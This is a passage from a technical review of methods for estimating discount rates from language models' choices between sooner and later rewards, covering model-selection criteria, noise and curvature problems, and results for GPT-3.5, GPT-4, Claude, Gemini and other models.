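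#### Comparing the forms on held-out cells

A form with more parameters always fits the data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so the comparison should rely on answers not used in the fit. The experimenter leaves out whole cells, fits each form to the rest and adds up the log-likelihood of the answers left out. Leaving out individual draws would be too easy a test, because the remaining draws from the same cell already indicate its choice probability. Leaving out cells where the forms' predictions differ also helps. In the table above, the one-month cells are much more useful for this than the 36-month ones.

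Held-out prediction can still favor the wrong form. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated choices from known models and counted how often different criteria identified the right one. In one comparison of two theories of risk with two parameters each, five-fold cross-validation recovered the simpler theory in 68% of simulations. AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for its number of parameters, recovered it in 48%. The other theory was flexible enough to fit almost any noise, and counting parameters does not measure that flexibility.

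The same thing happened with time preferences. Constant-sensitivity discounting, in which impatience can either fall or rise over time, imitates hyperbolic data so closely that all three criteria chose it too often. Cueva recommends minimum description length instead:

score = −ln L + ln Σ (highest likelihood for each possible dataset)

The sum runs over every dataset the experiment could have produced, so a form that could have fitted almost any of them has a large penalty. The preferred form is the one with the lowest score. In the risk comparison, this criterion recovered both theories 99% of the time. In a reanalysis of human time preferences, it favored hyperbolic discounting where the usual criteria favored constant sensitivity.

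A grid of repeated choices has too many possible datasets to list, so the penalty needs an approximation. A more practical safeguard is to simulate, as Cueva did, by generating answers from each fitted form, running the whole comparison on them, and counting how often it picks the form that generated them. If the comparison can't distinguish the forms in simulated data, its result on the real data is weak evidence.

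#### When noise looks hyperbolic

A falling estimated rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of noise make a constant rate appear to fall. *Variable time preference*, by He, Golman and Bhatia, studies a chooser whose monthly discount factor varies at random between choices and who also makes errors under the difference rule. The chooser picks between $5 now and $10 in a month, then between the same amounts with both payments delayed by a month.

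Suppose the factor averages 0.48 and is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.25 of that. In the first choice, the $10 is worth $4.80 on average, slightly less than the $5. In the second choice, the $5 is worth $2.40 on average, but the $10 is worth $2.51, because its value depends on the square of the factor, and variation in the factor raises the average of its square. The chooser therefore leans towards the sooner reward today and the later one next month, as a hyperbolic discounter might. In their example, this happens for any average factor between 0.46 and 0.50.

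This imitation can't occur under the ratio rule, because the sooner date cancels out at any rate the chooser draws, so moving both rewards by the same amount changes nothing. But a varying rate can make the break-even rate fall as the delay gets longer if the variation is lopsided. Suppose a model with a μ of 0.5 discounts at 20% in two thirds of its answers and at 300% in the rest, perhaps because it starts from different arguments. Its break-even rate is 79% for a one-month delay, 72% for twelve months and 44% for thirty-six. Pooling languages or wordings with very different rates would have the same effect, so the experimenter should fit them separately before concluding that the rate falls.

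He and colleagues found that a varying discount factor described people's individual choices better than the hyperbolic forms did. *Noisy Time Preference* (He and Bhatia, 2018) reports two experiments in which people chose between $100 and a later amount, and the hyperbolic pattern was weak in both. As the sooner date moved from today to nine months away, the share of choices for the later amount rose from 65.9% to 67.8% in the first experiment and from 47.6% to 49.1% in the second, where the trend was not statistically significant.

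Choices with only one sensible answer help to detect a varying discount rate. At an average monthly discount factor of 0.5, $15 in a month is worth the same as $7.50 now, so errors alone would give $10 now the same share of choices against either one. In an example by He and colleagues, that share is 92.4%. If the discount factor also varies, they calculate that the share falls to 80.0% against $15 in a month but stays at 92.4% against $7.50 now, since no discount rate can make $7.50 now better than $10 now. A language model that is much more consistent when both rewards arrive on the same date may have a varying rate, though it may also just find delays harder to handle.

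The difficulty of the task can have a similar effect. Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, describe people who are unsure what a delayed payment is worth to them and so lean towards a default answer:

average answer = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default

Suppose the true discount rate is 10% a year, λ is 0.8 and the default is half of the delayed amount. A payment of $100 in a month is worth $99.21 today, but the average answer is $89.37, which implies a rate of 285% a year. The implied rate is 21% for a delay of one year, 13% for three and 9.4% for ten. It is too high for short delays and slightly too low for very long ones because the answers change less with the delay than they should.

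Enke and Graeber asked people how certain they were of each valuation. Impatience declined five times as much with longer delays when people were somewhat uncertain as when they were certain. Embedding a math problem in the choice made people less certain and their discounting more hyperbolic, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that difficulty is a cause. Uncertainty did not predict whether people were more impatient about delays that began today, so present bias probably has a different source.

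Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, gave people tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The hyperbolic pattern was nearly identical, and patience can't explain it in these tasks because nobody had to wait.

A similar test for language models uses Fish and colleagues' control question, which tells the model to follow a stated interest rate and can be asked at any delay. If a model told to use 20% has a break-even rate near 20% for three years but 60% for one month, it has trouble with the arithmetic of short delays, and a discount rate that falls with delay in its ordinary answers is weak evidence about its preferences.

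### Curved utility

Goli and Singh's formula assumes straight-line utility. Suppose instead that the usefulness of a reward r is

u = r^(1 − ρ)

where ρ is 0 for a straight line and grows as additional tokens matter less. Putting this into the ratio rule gives

log-odds = (1/μ) × [(1 − ρ) × ln(r2/r1) − (d/12) × ln(1 + δ)]

A fit that ignores the curve divides the second coefficient by the first as usual, so it reports

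fitted ln(1 + δ) = true ln(1 + δ) / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, a true rate of 10% is estimated as 21%, since 1.1² is 1.21. The chooser gets only 22% more utility from 1,500 tokens than from 1,000, so it needs more interest to wait. The fitted μ is also too large by a factor of 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Unlike the other problems, utility curvature can't be detected from choices between dated rewards. A chooser with a rate of 10%, a ρ of 0.5 and a μ of 0.1 has exactly the same choice probabilities in every question as one with a rate of 21%, a ρ of 0 and a μ of 0.2, so more draws, other delays and better wordings can't separate them. Curvature of this form also can't explain a rate that falls as the delay grows, because it multiplies ln(1 + δ) by the same factor at every delay.

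Separating the two requires choices between lotteries that pay on the same date. Discounting plays no part in these choices, so they can reveal ρ. For example, someone with a ρ of 0.5 values an even chance of 3,000 tokens or nothing at 750 tokens for certain, whereas someone with a ρ of 0 values it at 1,500. Andersen and colleagues estimated both jointly for Danish adults, using lottery choices to determine the utility curve and dated payments to determine the discount rate given that curve.

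The estimated Danish discount rate was 25.2% a year assuming linear utility, and about 10% after allowing for curvature. In the simple formula above, that drop would correspond to a ρ of about 0.58, although the study's model of behavior was more elaborate. The main results also held with hyperbolic instead of exponential discounting. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) later explained in *Discounting Behavior* that the correction is needed because a discount rate applies to the utility people receive at each date, not to the money.

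The same repair would work for a language model. The experimenter adds lotteries over a similar range of tokens, in the same role and format as the main questions, and fits everything jointly with a shared ρ and a separate μ for each task:

ln L = ln L(lotteries; ρ, μ₁) + ln L(dated rewards; ρ, δ, μ₂)

All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk averse, so a ρ of zero would be a poor default. But the correction assumes that caution about gambles comes from how the chooser values amounts. A model might avoid gambles only because so much financial advice recommends caution, in which case ρ would not measure how it values 2,000 certain tokens. Curvature doesn't by itself explain any of the well-known patterns in human intertemporal choice, which is why He and colleagues kept utility linear.

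Reporting both rates is best. The uncorrected rate predicts which token offers the model will accept and is the right one to compare with human studies that also assumed linear utility. The corrected rate is closer to what economists mean by time preference, if the lotteries measure the right utility curve.

### Choices that do not rise with the later reward

All these repairs assume that a larger later reward makes the later option more likely. Goli and Singh turned this into a formal condition. They call a random utility U "proper" if, for every pair of dates t1 and t2 and every sooner reward r1, the probability

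P(U(t2, r2) > U(t1, r1))

increases with r2. Exponential, hyperbolic and present-biased choosers all satisfy the condition, however impatient they are. A model that fails it has no discount rate under any of these forms.

To test it, they coded later choices as 1 and sooner ones as 0, and regressed this on the difference between the two rewards, with a separate constant for every combination of language and delay and standard errors clustered by cell. A proper chooser should have a positive coefficient, but GPT-3.5's did not differ from zero.

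The separate constants are essential because the largest rewards in this design come with the longest delays. A chooser who dislikes waiting could therefore take the later option less often when its reward is large, and without them the coefficient could be negative even if there were no violation.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Rewards enter the regression in tokens, and about 89% of the variation in reward within delays comes from the 36-month questions, where the later reward ranges from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens. A model could therefore pass by responding only to the 27,000-token offer. Using ln(r2/r1) as the predictor lowers the 36-month questions' share to 54%.

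A separate logistic regression for each delay, with a constant and ln(r2/r1), is an even better check. Every slope should be positive. Under the ratio rule, every slope should also equal 1/μ, so comparing the slopes shows whether a single noise parameter fits all the delays.

Individual reversals between neighboring offers are not a good reason to reject a model. If the true shares of later choices at two offers are 40% and 50%, ten draws at each offer will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A slope that is flat or negative across a wide range of offers is a more serious problem, and adding terms to the fit won't fix it.

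### An order for the checks

The order of the checks matters because one problem can hide another or be mistaken for it. For example, an unmodelled order effect flattens the slopes that the "proper" test relies on.

1. Compare the two listing orders, question by question. Keep the position term, or average the log-odds of the two orders if the effect varies between questions.
2. Fit a slope for each delay. If the slopes are near zero or negative, try larger rewards, and stop if that fails. If they are positive but very different, don't report a single μ.
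3. For each delay, find the later reward at which the model is indifferent and plot ln(r2/r1) against the delay. A constant rate gives a straight line through zero, a fixed dislike of the later option gives a straight line that starts above zero, and a falling rate gives a line that bends downwards.
4. If the line is straight but starts above zero, keep the intercept. Compare immediate and postponed sooner rewards to see whether present bias is the cause.
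5. If the line bends, repeat the plot for each wording and language separately, and run the stated-rate control at every delay. Fit the hyperbolic form and compare it on held-out cells only if the bend survives both.
6. Add the lotteries last. They rescale δ without affecting the earlier checks, and they are unnecessary if the aim is only to predict choices between token rewards.
7. Refit with all the terms that remain, cluster by wording, and publish δ and μ from before and after each addition.

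## The estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Goli and Singh were the first to fit the discounted random utility model to a language model's choices. Their 2023 paper, *Exploring the Influence of Language on Time-Reward Perceptions in Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-3.5 looks more patient in some languages than in others, depending on their grammar. They later added GPT-4, estimated discount rates from its answers, and published the expanded study in *Marketing Science* as *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024).

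English speakers usually mark the future with "will" or "going to", while German speakers can use the present tense, as in "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino" ("I go to the cinema tomorrow"). The economist Keith Chen found in 2013 that speakers of languages with weak future marking, such as German and Mandarin, save more and plan further ahead than speakers of languages with strong marking, such as English and Spanish. Goli and Singh wanted to know whether a language model would show the same difference.

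### One set of questions, three sets of answers

Every question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger reward later. The 63 questions combined nine delays, from 1 to 36 months, with seven offered rates, from 5% to 200%. The later reward ranged from 1,004 tokens (5% for one month) to 27,000 tokens (200% for three years). With 22 languages, this made 1,386 cells, one for each question in each language.

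Each draw used a temperature of 1 and started with the pre-written agreement to take part. The order of the options was balanced. GPT itself translated the prompts from English.

GPT-4 answered the questions in two formats. In one it gave only the number of its choice, and in the other it was prompted to think step by step before choosing. GPT-4 cost about 30 times as much to query as GPT-3.5, so it was asked for 10 answers per cell instead of 100.

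| | GPT-3.5, plain answers | GPT-4, plain answers | GPT-4, reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws per cell | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Total draws | 138,600 | 13,860 | 13,860 |
| Share of later choices | 22% | 16% | 34.5% |

GPT-3.5 is more patient than GPT-4 by these shares when both give plain answers. But GPT-3.5 took the later option about as often at 5% a year as at 200%, so its share doesn't measure the return it would need to wait.

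### Why GPT-3.5 has no discount rate

GPT-3.5 took the later option a third to half as often at delays of at least a year as at delays of six months or less. The first version of the study treated this as evidence against discounting. Goli and Singh reasoned that an exponential or hyperbolic chooser would take the later option equally often at every delay, because the yearly rates offered were the same.

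That argument fails under the ratio rule. A noisy chooser whose discount rate is higher than the rate of return on most of the offers also waits less often as the delay grows, because the log-odds are proportional to the delay. The better evidence is that GPT-3.5's choices did not respond to the reward when the delay was fixed. Goli and Singh therefore fitted no discount rate to its answers.

They also checked whether GPT-3.5 could compare amounts at all. In 107,800 further draws, it chose between 1,000 tokens and a larger reward of 1,041 to 7,376 tokens, both due on the same date. It took the larger reward 74% of the time. Each additional 1,000 tokens raised that share by 1.2 percentage points, so the fitted line rises only from about 71% at 1,041 tokens to 79% at 7,376.

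GPT-3.5's choices do respond to the reward, but in a strange way. Under the ratio rule, a chooser who picks 1,041 tokens over 1,000 about 71% of the time has a μ of 0.044 and would almost never turn down 7,376. GPT-3.5's choices seem to have depended on which number was larger, but not much on how much larger it was.

Goli and Singh describe GPT-3.5's preferences as lexicographic, which means here that the date decides the choice and the reward matters only when the dates are the same. A strictly lexicographic chooser would never have taken the later option and would always have taken the larger reward on a shared date, so they use a looser definition. Under it, the choice may be random, but its probabilities can depend on the rewards only when the dates are the same.

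#### A different format gave a different result

The question format may be partly responsible. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between a reward today and a reward in one month, at 25 different pairs of prices. To measure how closely the division followed the prices, they used a correlation that equals −1 when the model always buys relatively less of a reward as it becomes relatively more expensive. The correlation averaged −0.966 for GPT-3.5 and −0.788 for people doing the same task.

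GPT-3.5 did much worse when the task changed slightly. The correlation weakened to −0.497 when the model picked one of 11 ready-made divisions, and to −0.116 when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point. Chen and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar list of options made the model more likely to choose the first or last item.

In the original format, GPT-3.5's estimated weights were 0.504 on today's reward and 0.496 on next month's, which correspond to a discount rate of about 21% a year. For people, the weight of 0.513 on today's reward corresponds to about 87%. GPT-3.5 therefore looks more patient than people when it divides a budget, but it has no measurable discount rate when it chooses between two dated rewards.

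### GPT-4's discount rates

GPT-4 did take the later option more often as the offered rate rose, both with and without reasoning. Goli and Singh estimated δ and μ for each language, then pooled the 10 languages with weak future marking and the 12 with strong marking. The 95% intervals for δ were:

| | Weak future marking | Strong future marking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 1.715 to 1.948 | 1.948 to 2.210 |
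| Reasoned answers | 1.206 to 1.367 | 1.301 to 1.470 |

A δ of 1.948 is a rate of 194.8% a year. In plain answers, the estimate was above 100% in every language.

Goli and Singh repeated the questions with real currencies. The estimated discount rate was 119% for US dollars in English (standard error 1.8 percentage points) and 129% for kroner in Danish (standard error 11.4 points). Both are well below the pooled estimates from plain answers about tokens, so part of GPT-4's impatience may have come from the invented currency.

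The rates are still high compared with those in the human studies Goli and Singh cite. Shelley's experiments in 1993 and 1994 found rates of 4% to 30% for dollars. For Danish adults, Harrison, Lau and Williams (2002) found 28% and Andersen and colleagues found 25.2%. The 25.2% figure assumes linear utility, as Goli and Singh's formula does, so curvature doesn't explain why GPT-4's rate in kroner is five times as high.

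All seven human studies they list for similar time frames have rates below 100%, but other human estimates are much higher. Thaler's one-year question implies a rate of 233%, which is above both of GPT-4's pooled estimates. GPT-4 was less patient than the Danes in these experiments, but the evidence doesn't show that it was less patient than people in general.

### How much depends on the highest offer

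The plain-answer estimates are all above 100%, but 200% was the only one of the seven offered rates above that level. The exact estimates therefore depend on how often GPT-4 accepted 200% and on the assumed shape of the curve. For the languages with strong future marking, most of the interval lies above 200%, where the estimate extrapolates beyond every rate offered.

How serious this is depends on the noise parameter, μ. Goli and Singh estimated μ for every language, but the preprint doesn't report the values. The share of later choices still allows a rough estimate. If the same parameters applied in all languages and δ were 195%, a μ of about 0.1 would produce GPT-4's 16% share of later choices across the 63 questions. For reasoned answers, a δ of 134% and a share of 34.5% imply a μ of about 0.4.

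These are only guides, because languages differ and the maximum-likelihood fit weights long delays more heavily than a simple average does. The journal provides Goli and Singh's replication files, and refitting the model to the original choices would be much better than working backwards from averages.

If μ was about 0.1 in the plain answers, the questions at 200% supplied about 95% of the information about δ. Half of all the information came from one question, which offered 1,000 tokens in one month or 27,000 tokens in 37 months. GPT-4 answered it ten times per language. If the model did not treat 27,000 tokens as 27 times as good as 1,000, the estimate of δ would be off by a corresponding amount. A higher μ would spread the information more evenly, but a few offers at 150%, 300% and 400% would have done so more reliably.

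The fit also has no intercept and no position term. Goli and Singh balanced the order of the options because earlier work had found that GPT-3.5 favors whichever comes first. But balancing does little to protect the estimate of δ from this bias in the plain answers, where the offers barely extend to both sides of the break-even rate. The design's nine delays and two listing orders are enough to estimate both missing terms. Until someone does so, the plain-answer estimates show that GPT-4 usually refused rates of up to 100%, but they don't determine its discount rate.

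This problem affects the reasoned estimates less because they fall between two offered rates, 100% and 200%. The pooled intervals are most doubtful above 200%, where there were no offers that could have contradicted the curve.

### Ten languages against twelve

GPT-4 had lower discount rates in the languages with weak future marking, as Chen's findings about people would predict. In plain answers, the midpoints of the pooled intervals are 183% for these languages and 208% for those with strong future marking. The widths of the intervals imply that this difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 9 points. That would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference if sampling were the only source of uncertainty.

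The difference is smaller, about 10 points, when GPT-4 reasons first. The 95% interval is −2 to 22, so the reasoned answers are compatible with no difference.

Differences between languages also add more uncertainty here than sampling does. A claim about grammar has to hold across languages, and the two groups have only 10 and 12. Languages within a group differ widely for reasons that may be unrelated to the future tense. GPT-4 chose the later option 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian.

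GPT-3.5 chose the later option 23.2% of the time in languages with weak marking and 20.4% of the time in those with strong marking. Goli and Singh report that this difference of 2.8 percentage points is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.7 points. But the difference depends on two languages. Malay, which has weak marking, had the highest share of later choices at 37.2%, and Russian, which has strong marking, had the lowest at 6.6%. Without these two languages, both groups average about 21.6%.

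The standard error is so small because Goli and Singh clustered by cell, which treats the 63 cells in a language as independent. The estimates range from 6.6% to 37.2% across 22 languages, which suggests a standard deviation of about 8 points. If each language counts as one observation, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

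Even 22 may overstate the number of independent observations. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, all in the weak group, are closely related, as are Malay and Indonesian. Similar results in two related languages could come from shared vocabulary or similar training text. The machine translations are another possible cause. Several independent translations per language would separate the effect of the wording from that of the language.

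#### Looking for an explanation in the written reasons

Goli and Singh sorted GPT-4's written reasons into three themes using a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. The themes were risk and uncertainty, investment and opportunity cost, and urgent needs. GPT-4's reasons contained about 21% less discussion of risk, 14% more of opportunity cost and 8% less of urgency in languages with strong marking than in those with weak marking. These percentages are relative to the average for each theme.

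They suggest that differences in attitudes to risk might explain most of the difference in patience. The direction of the result makes this doubtful. Uncertainty about whether a later payment will arrive is a reason to take the sooner one, so less discussion of risk should go with more patience, but the languages with less discussion of risk had higher discount rates. The additional discussion of opportunity cost in those languages fits better, because someone who can invest 1,000 tokens early has a reason not to wait. However, a topic model measures how much of the text is about a theme, not which option the argument favors.

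### What reasoning changed

Asking GPT-4 to reason had a much larger effect than the grouping of languages. It lowered the midpoint of the discount-rate interval from 183% to 129% for languages with weak marking and from 208% to 139% for those with strong marking. It also changed the ranking of languages by how patient GPT-4's choices were, so reasoning probably did more than make the same preferences easier to express.

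In the example that Goli and Singh print, GPT-4 was offered 1,000 tokens in one month or 1,562 in 25 months. Its answer covered whether it might need money soon, whether tokens might lose value, and whether it could earn more by investing the first payment. The answer said there wasn't enough information to decide, assumed that the value of tokens was stable, and chose the later payment. Waiting earned 25% a year, far below the pooled discount-rate estimates for reasoned answers.

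Such choices were common. The 200% offers were the only ones above the pooled discount rate, so a chooser with that rate and no noise would have taken the later option in one seventh of the draws, or 14%. GPT-4 took it in 34.5%. Even if GPT-4 accepted every offer at 200%, nearly three fifths of its choices of the later option came at rates below the pooled discount rate. Discount rates below 100% in some languages explain part of this, but probably not all of it.

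The rise in later choices from 16% to 34.5% overstates the gain in patience. If μ stayed at roughly 0.1, lowering δ from 195% to 134% would raise the share of later choices to only about 24%. The rest of the increase would have to come from noisier choices, which move the share closer to 50%. Some of this apparent noise may reflect which argument GPT-4 happened to write first.

Reasoning also changes the question the model answers. The plain prompt gives two amounts and two dates. With the step-by-step prompt, the model also makes assumptions about its finances and the currency, and bases its choice on them. A fairer comparison would supply the same facts in both formats, for example that the payments are certain and the value of the tokens is fixed. If the rates still differed, reasoning itself would be the more likely cause.

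Goli and Singh raise a similar problem with the comparison to people. Earlier experiments found that people's decisions can change when they have to examine their reasons. The human discount rates they cite come from studies that only asked people to choose between two options. The lower rate from GPT-4's reasoned answers is closer to those human rates, but the task that produced it is less comparable to the human studies.

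### Using the estimates in place of human answers

Goli and Singh conclude that researchers should not use GPT's answers to measure human preferences directly. Goli says in the publisher's announcement (INFORMS, *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses*, 2024) that doing so "could be misleading". According to the abstract of the published article, asking GPT for reasons reduces the discrepancy with human answers but does not remove it.

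Their own results support this caution. A researcher with no human data could have reported a discount rate of about 208% from plain answers in languages with strong marking, 139% from reasoned answers in the same languages, or 119% from questions about dollars in English. Nothing in the model's answers shows which of these is closest to the human rate. A researcher could choose the format that best matches human rates only where those rates are already known.

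They are more optimistic about using the written reasons to generate hypotheses. For instance, the reasons might suggest that worries about risk make people less willing to wait as the delay grows, which researchers could then test in an experiment with people. The model's discount rate doesn't have to be accurate for this use, but the explanations still call for some caution, since GPT-4's own answers already cast some doubt on the proposed link between grammar and risk.

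## Discount rates found with other methods and newer models

GPT-4's estimated discount rate for dollars, 119% a year, came from one set of questions and one choice rule. Studies that used other questions and other ways of fitting a rate have estimated rates from about 4% to several thousand percent a year. Some of them tested newer models, but they also changed the amounts, the delays and the person the model was choosing for, any of which could change the estimate.

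### Converting to a yearly rate

The studies report their results on different scales. Some use a continuously compounded rate r, which corresponds to a discount rate of

δ = exp(r) − 1

The difference between a continuous rate and δ is small at low rates. A continuous rate of 6.8% corresponds to a δ of 7.0%, and a continuous rate of 11.4% to a δ of 12.1%.

Others fit a hyperbolic curve and report k, usually per day. A hyperbolic chooser has no single yearly rate, so the conversion needs a delay. For a delay of D days from today, the equivalent constant rate is

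δ = (1 + kD)^(365/D) − 1

| k per day | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 77% | 73% | 58% | 31% |
| 0.0043 | 338% | 277% | 157% | 55% |
| 0.013 | 5,400% | 2,200% | 475% | 90% |

The choice of delay hardly matters for a patient chooser, but it changes the values in the bottom row by a factor of 60. The one-year column is the natural one to compare with other studies, although it often requires extending the curve beyond the delays the experimenter asked about.

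### Switching points in early models

Ross and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller amount immediately. They drew 100 answers for each of 217 combinations of amount and delay. For each delay, they looked for the immediate amount at which the model chose each option half the time, then fitted a hyperbolic curve to these amounts.

Under the ratio rule, the 50% point doesn't depend on the noise parameter μ, so this method can recover the right break-even rate from noisy answers. But it ignores the rest of the curve, so the result doesn't show whether a model moves gradually from one option to the other or switches at a single amount.

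The fitted k also depends on the range of delays. A chooser with a constant discount rate of 5% a year would accept $952 today in place of $1,000 in one year, which implies a k of 0.05 per year. The same chooser would accept $87 today in place of $1,000 in 50 years, for a k of 0.21. A curve fitted to dollar amounts gives the most weight to delays at which the reward has lost about half its value, so the estimate for this chooser would fall between the two.

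The three models that passed the consistency checks, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, all discounted more steeply than the human subjects in the comparison data. The study is mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023 and early 2024, and a study of newer models reached the opposite conclusion.

### Sixteen models choosing for a user

Fish and colleagues asked their $100 questions, in which the model chooses for a user, at four delays and with closely spaced later amounts:

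| Delay | Later amounts | Step | Highest yearly rate offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | $0.10 | 80% |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | $0.50 | 32% |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 | 20% |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 | 20% |

With 20 draws per question, this comes to 4,800 answers from each model. The prompt asked for an explanation as well as a choice.

To estimate the rate, they compared the share of later choices at each amount with a step function. The function is 0 below the amount at which a chooser with a given interest rate would be indifferent, and 1 above it. The fitted rate is the one whose step functions are closest to the model's answers, averaged over the four delays. Their reliability score is one minus the remaining distance. A model that follows a single rate perfectly scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.5.

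At a single delay, this method gives the same answer as the method of Ross and colleagues if the share of later choices rises steadily with the amount. Suppose the model takes the later option with frequency f at some amount. Moving the step past that amount changes the error there from 1 − f to f, which reduces the error if f is below one half. The best step is therefore at the 50% point.

Converted to δ, the pooled rates ranged from 3.9% a year for GPT-5 mini to 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a median of about 6%. The limited offers don't explain these low figures, because a model with a discount rate of 119% a year would have refused every amount in the experiment, and its pooled estimate would have been the highest rate the fit allowed, a continuous 20%. No model's estimate was close to that limit.

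The lowest fitted rates are well above zero, so the models were responding to the amounts. A high reliability score alone does not show this, because a model that always took the later option would also score 1, with a rate close to zero.

#### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet

The best-controlled comparison across generations is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which answered the same questions at the same temperature without extended thinking. The pooled discount rate fell from 12.1% for the older model to 7.0% for the newer one, and reliability rose from 0.80 to 0.91. A change in noise alone shouldn't move the 50% point, so the newer model seems to accept lower returns.

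The reliability scores also allow a rough estimate of the noise parameter. If the answers follow the ratio rule and the range of amounts is wide enough, the area between the model's curve and the step is about 1.39 × μ × the break-even amount. Dividing by the width of the range gives the distance that the reliability score subtracts from 1. Solving for μ, with a correction where the range cuts off part of the curve, gives these values:

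| Delay | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: δ | Reliability | Implied μ | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: δ | Reliability | Implied μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13.0% | 0.84 | 0.007 | 6.8% | 0.96 | 0.0015 |
| 6 months | 11.7% | 0.82 | 0.019 | 7.1% | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| 1 year | 10.4% | 0.81 | 0.025 | 5.9% | 0.94 | 0.008 |
| 5 years | 13.4% | 0.76 | 0.14 | 9.4% | 0.88 | 0.08 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet is less noisy at every delay. But for both models μ is at least twenty times as large at five years as at one month, while the ratio rule requires it to be the same at every delay. A discount rate that varies between draws would produce this pattern, since the same variation in the yearly rate matters more over a longer wait. A small, fixed share of careless answers would also produce it, because the range of amounts widens with the delay and the score counts errors across the whole range. The original answers would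 show which explanation is right, since careless choices would appear even at amounts far from the break-even point.

Newer models are not consistently more patient. In Google's Gemini family, the pooled rate fell from 7.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rose to 12.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Reliability, however, tended to rise with release date across the sixteen models. The newest came out in November 2025, so these rates may not hold for later models.

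#### Do the rates fall with the delay?

For nine of the sixteen models, the one-month questions gave the highest rate. The gap was largest for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose rates were 28.1% for one month, 13.2% for six months, 12.7% for one year and 9.4% for five years. In one of 20 draws it turned down $105 in a month, explaining that for most users the trouble of waiting and keeping track of the payment would outweigh a $5 gain. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may be taking this kind of inconvenience into account.

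Mazeika and colleagues (2025) proposed the other candidate, hyperbolic discounting, in *Utility Engineering*. They built discount curves from models' choices between pairs of outcomes and reported that larger models fit a hyperbolic curve better. They fitted a utility function to the choices, so inconsistent answers worsen the fit and are not estimated separately as noise.

The hyperbolic form doesn't explain Gemini's one-month rate. A k of 0.12 per year gives yearly rates of 12.7%, 12.4%, 12.0% and 9.9% at the four delays, which is close to the observed rates at six months and longer but less than half the observed rate at one month. When discounting is this mild, a hyperbolic curve is almost indistinguishable from a constant rate over the first year, so it can't produce a sharp rise at one month. A fixed cost of waiting can produce that rise, and it would only need to be about a dollar,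 because Gemini's break-even amount for one month was $102.09, about a dollar more than the hyperbolic curve predicts. Present bias would also fit, since the sooner payment was always immediate.

The longer delays are a bigger problem for the hyperbolic account. A hyperbolic curve implies a lower rate over five years than over one, but the five-year rate was higher for twelve of the sixteen models, including both Claude models in the table. Some of these differences are tiny, and a few of the five-year reliability scores are poor, but the results give little support to hyperbolic discounting as a general description of these models. A higher yearly rate over five years might be reasonable if it reflects a greater risk that the payment won't arrive.

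### A questionnaire designed for people

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models Kris Kirby's 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a standard psychological test. Each item offers a choice between a smaller amount today and a larger one after a delay of one week to about six months, with all amounts under $100. The models' k values were below 0.005 per day, three to eight times lower than the human controls' value of about 0.013. Those ratios imply values of roughly 0.0016 to 0.0043 per day for the models, or 58% to 157% a year on the one-year scale, compared with 475% for the humans.

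The questionnaire measures k in coarse steps. One item offers $67 today or $75 in 119 days, and a chooser with a k of 0.0010 would be indifferent. Another offers $69 today or $85 in 91 days, where the break-even k is 0.0025. Someone who takes the money today in the first item but waits in the second gets a score of 0.0016, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The two break-even points correspond to constant yearly rates of 41% and 131%, so choosers with yearly rates of 50% and 120% would get the same score.

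The usual scoring picks the k that agrees with the most answers. It has no noise parameter, so occasional mistakes just lower the agreement. If a model answers many items at random, its score tends to move towards the middle of the scale, around 0.006, or about 220% a year. Noise can therefore make a patient model look impatient, which doesn't happen with the 50% point under the ratio rule.

These results disagree with those of Fish and colleagues, although language models appear fairly patient in both. A model that discounts at 7% a year should accept all but the least generous offers in the questionnaire and score about 0.00025. The reported values are 6 to 17 times as high. Either the models behave differently with these smaller amounts and shorter delays, or their answers include enough noise to raise the score.

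### Answers that don't give a usable rate

Mazyaki and colleagues gave twelve models a list of eight questions in a single prompt. Each question offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. The model had to reply with the number of the first question in which it would choose to wait the four weeks.

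Even small gains imply very high yearly rates because the wait is only three weeks. Gaining one cent on 19 cents is a return of 143% a year, gaining two cents on 18 is 521%, and gaining seven cents on 13, at the end of the list, is about 175,000%. All of the rates that Fish and colleagues found would lead to a switch at the second question, so those models could not be distinguished using this list.

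The study reports discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. These appear to cover the three-week wait, since 19/20 is 0.95. On that reading, the yearly discount rates are 143% to almost 400,000%. Treating the factors as yearly would give rates of 5% to 61%.

Asking for the switching point also hides noise within a single reply, because the format allows only one number and a model can't switch back and forth. Noise appears only when the question is repeated, and an average of random numbers between 1 and 8 would look like a moderate preference. Mazyaki and colleagues describe the answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model as so scattered that they resembled random numbers, while Grok 3 and a Gemma model gave the same answer every time.

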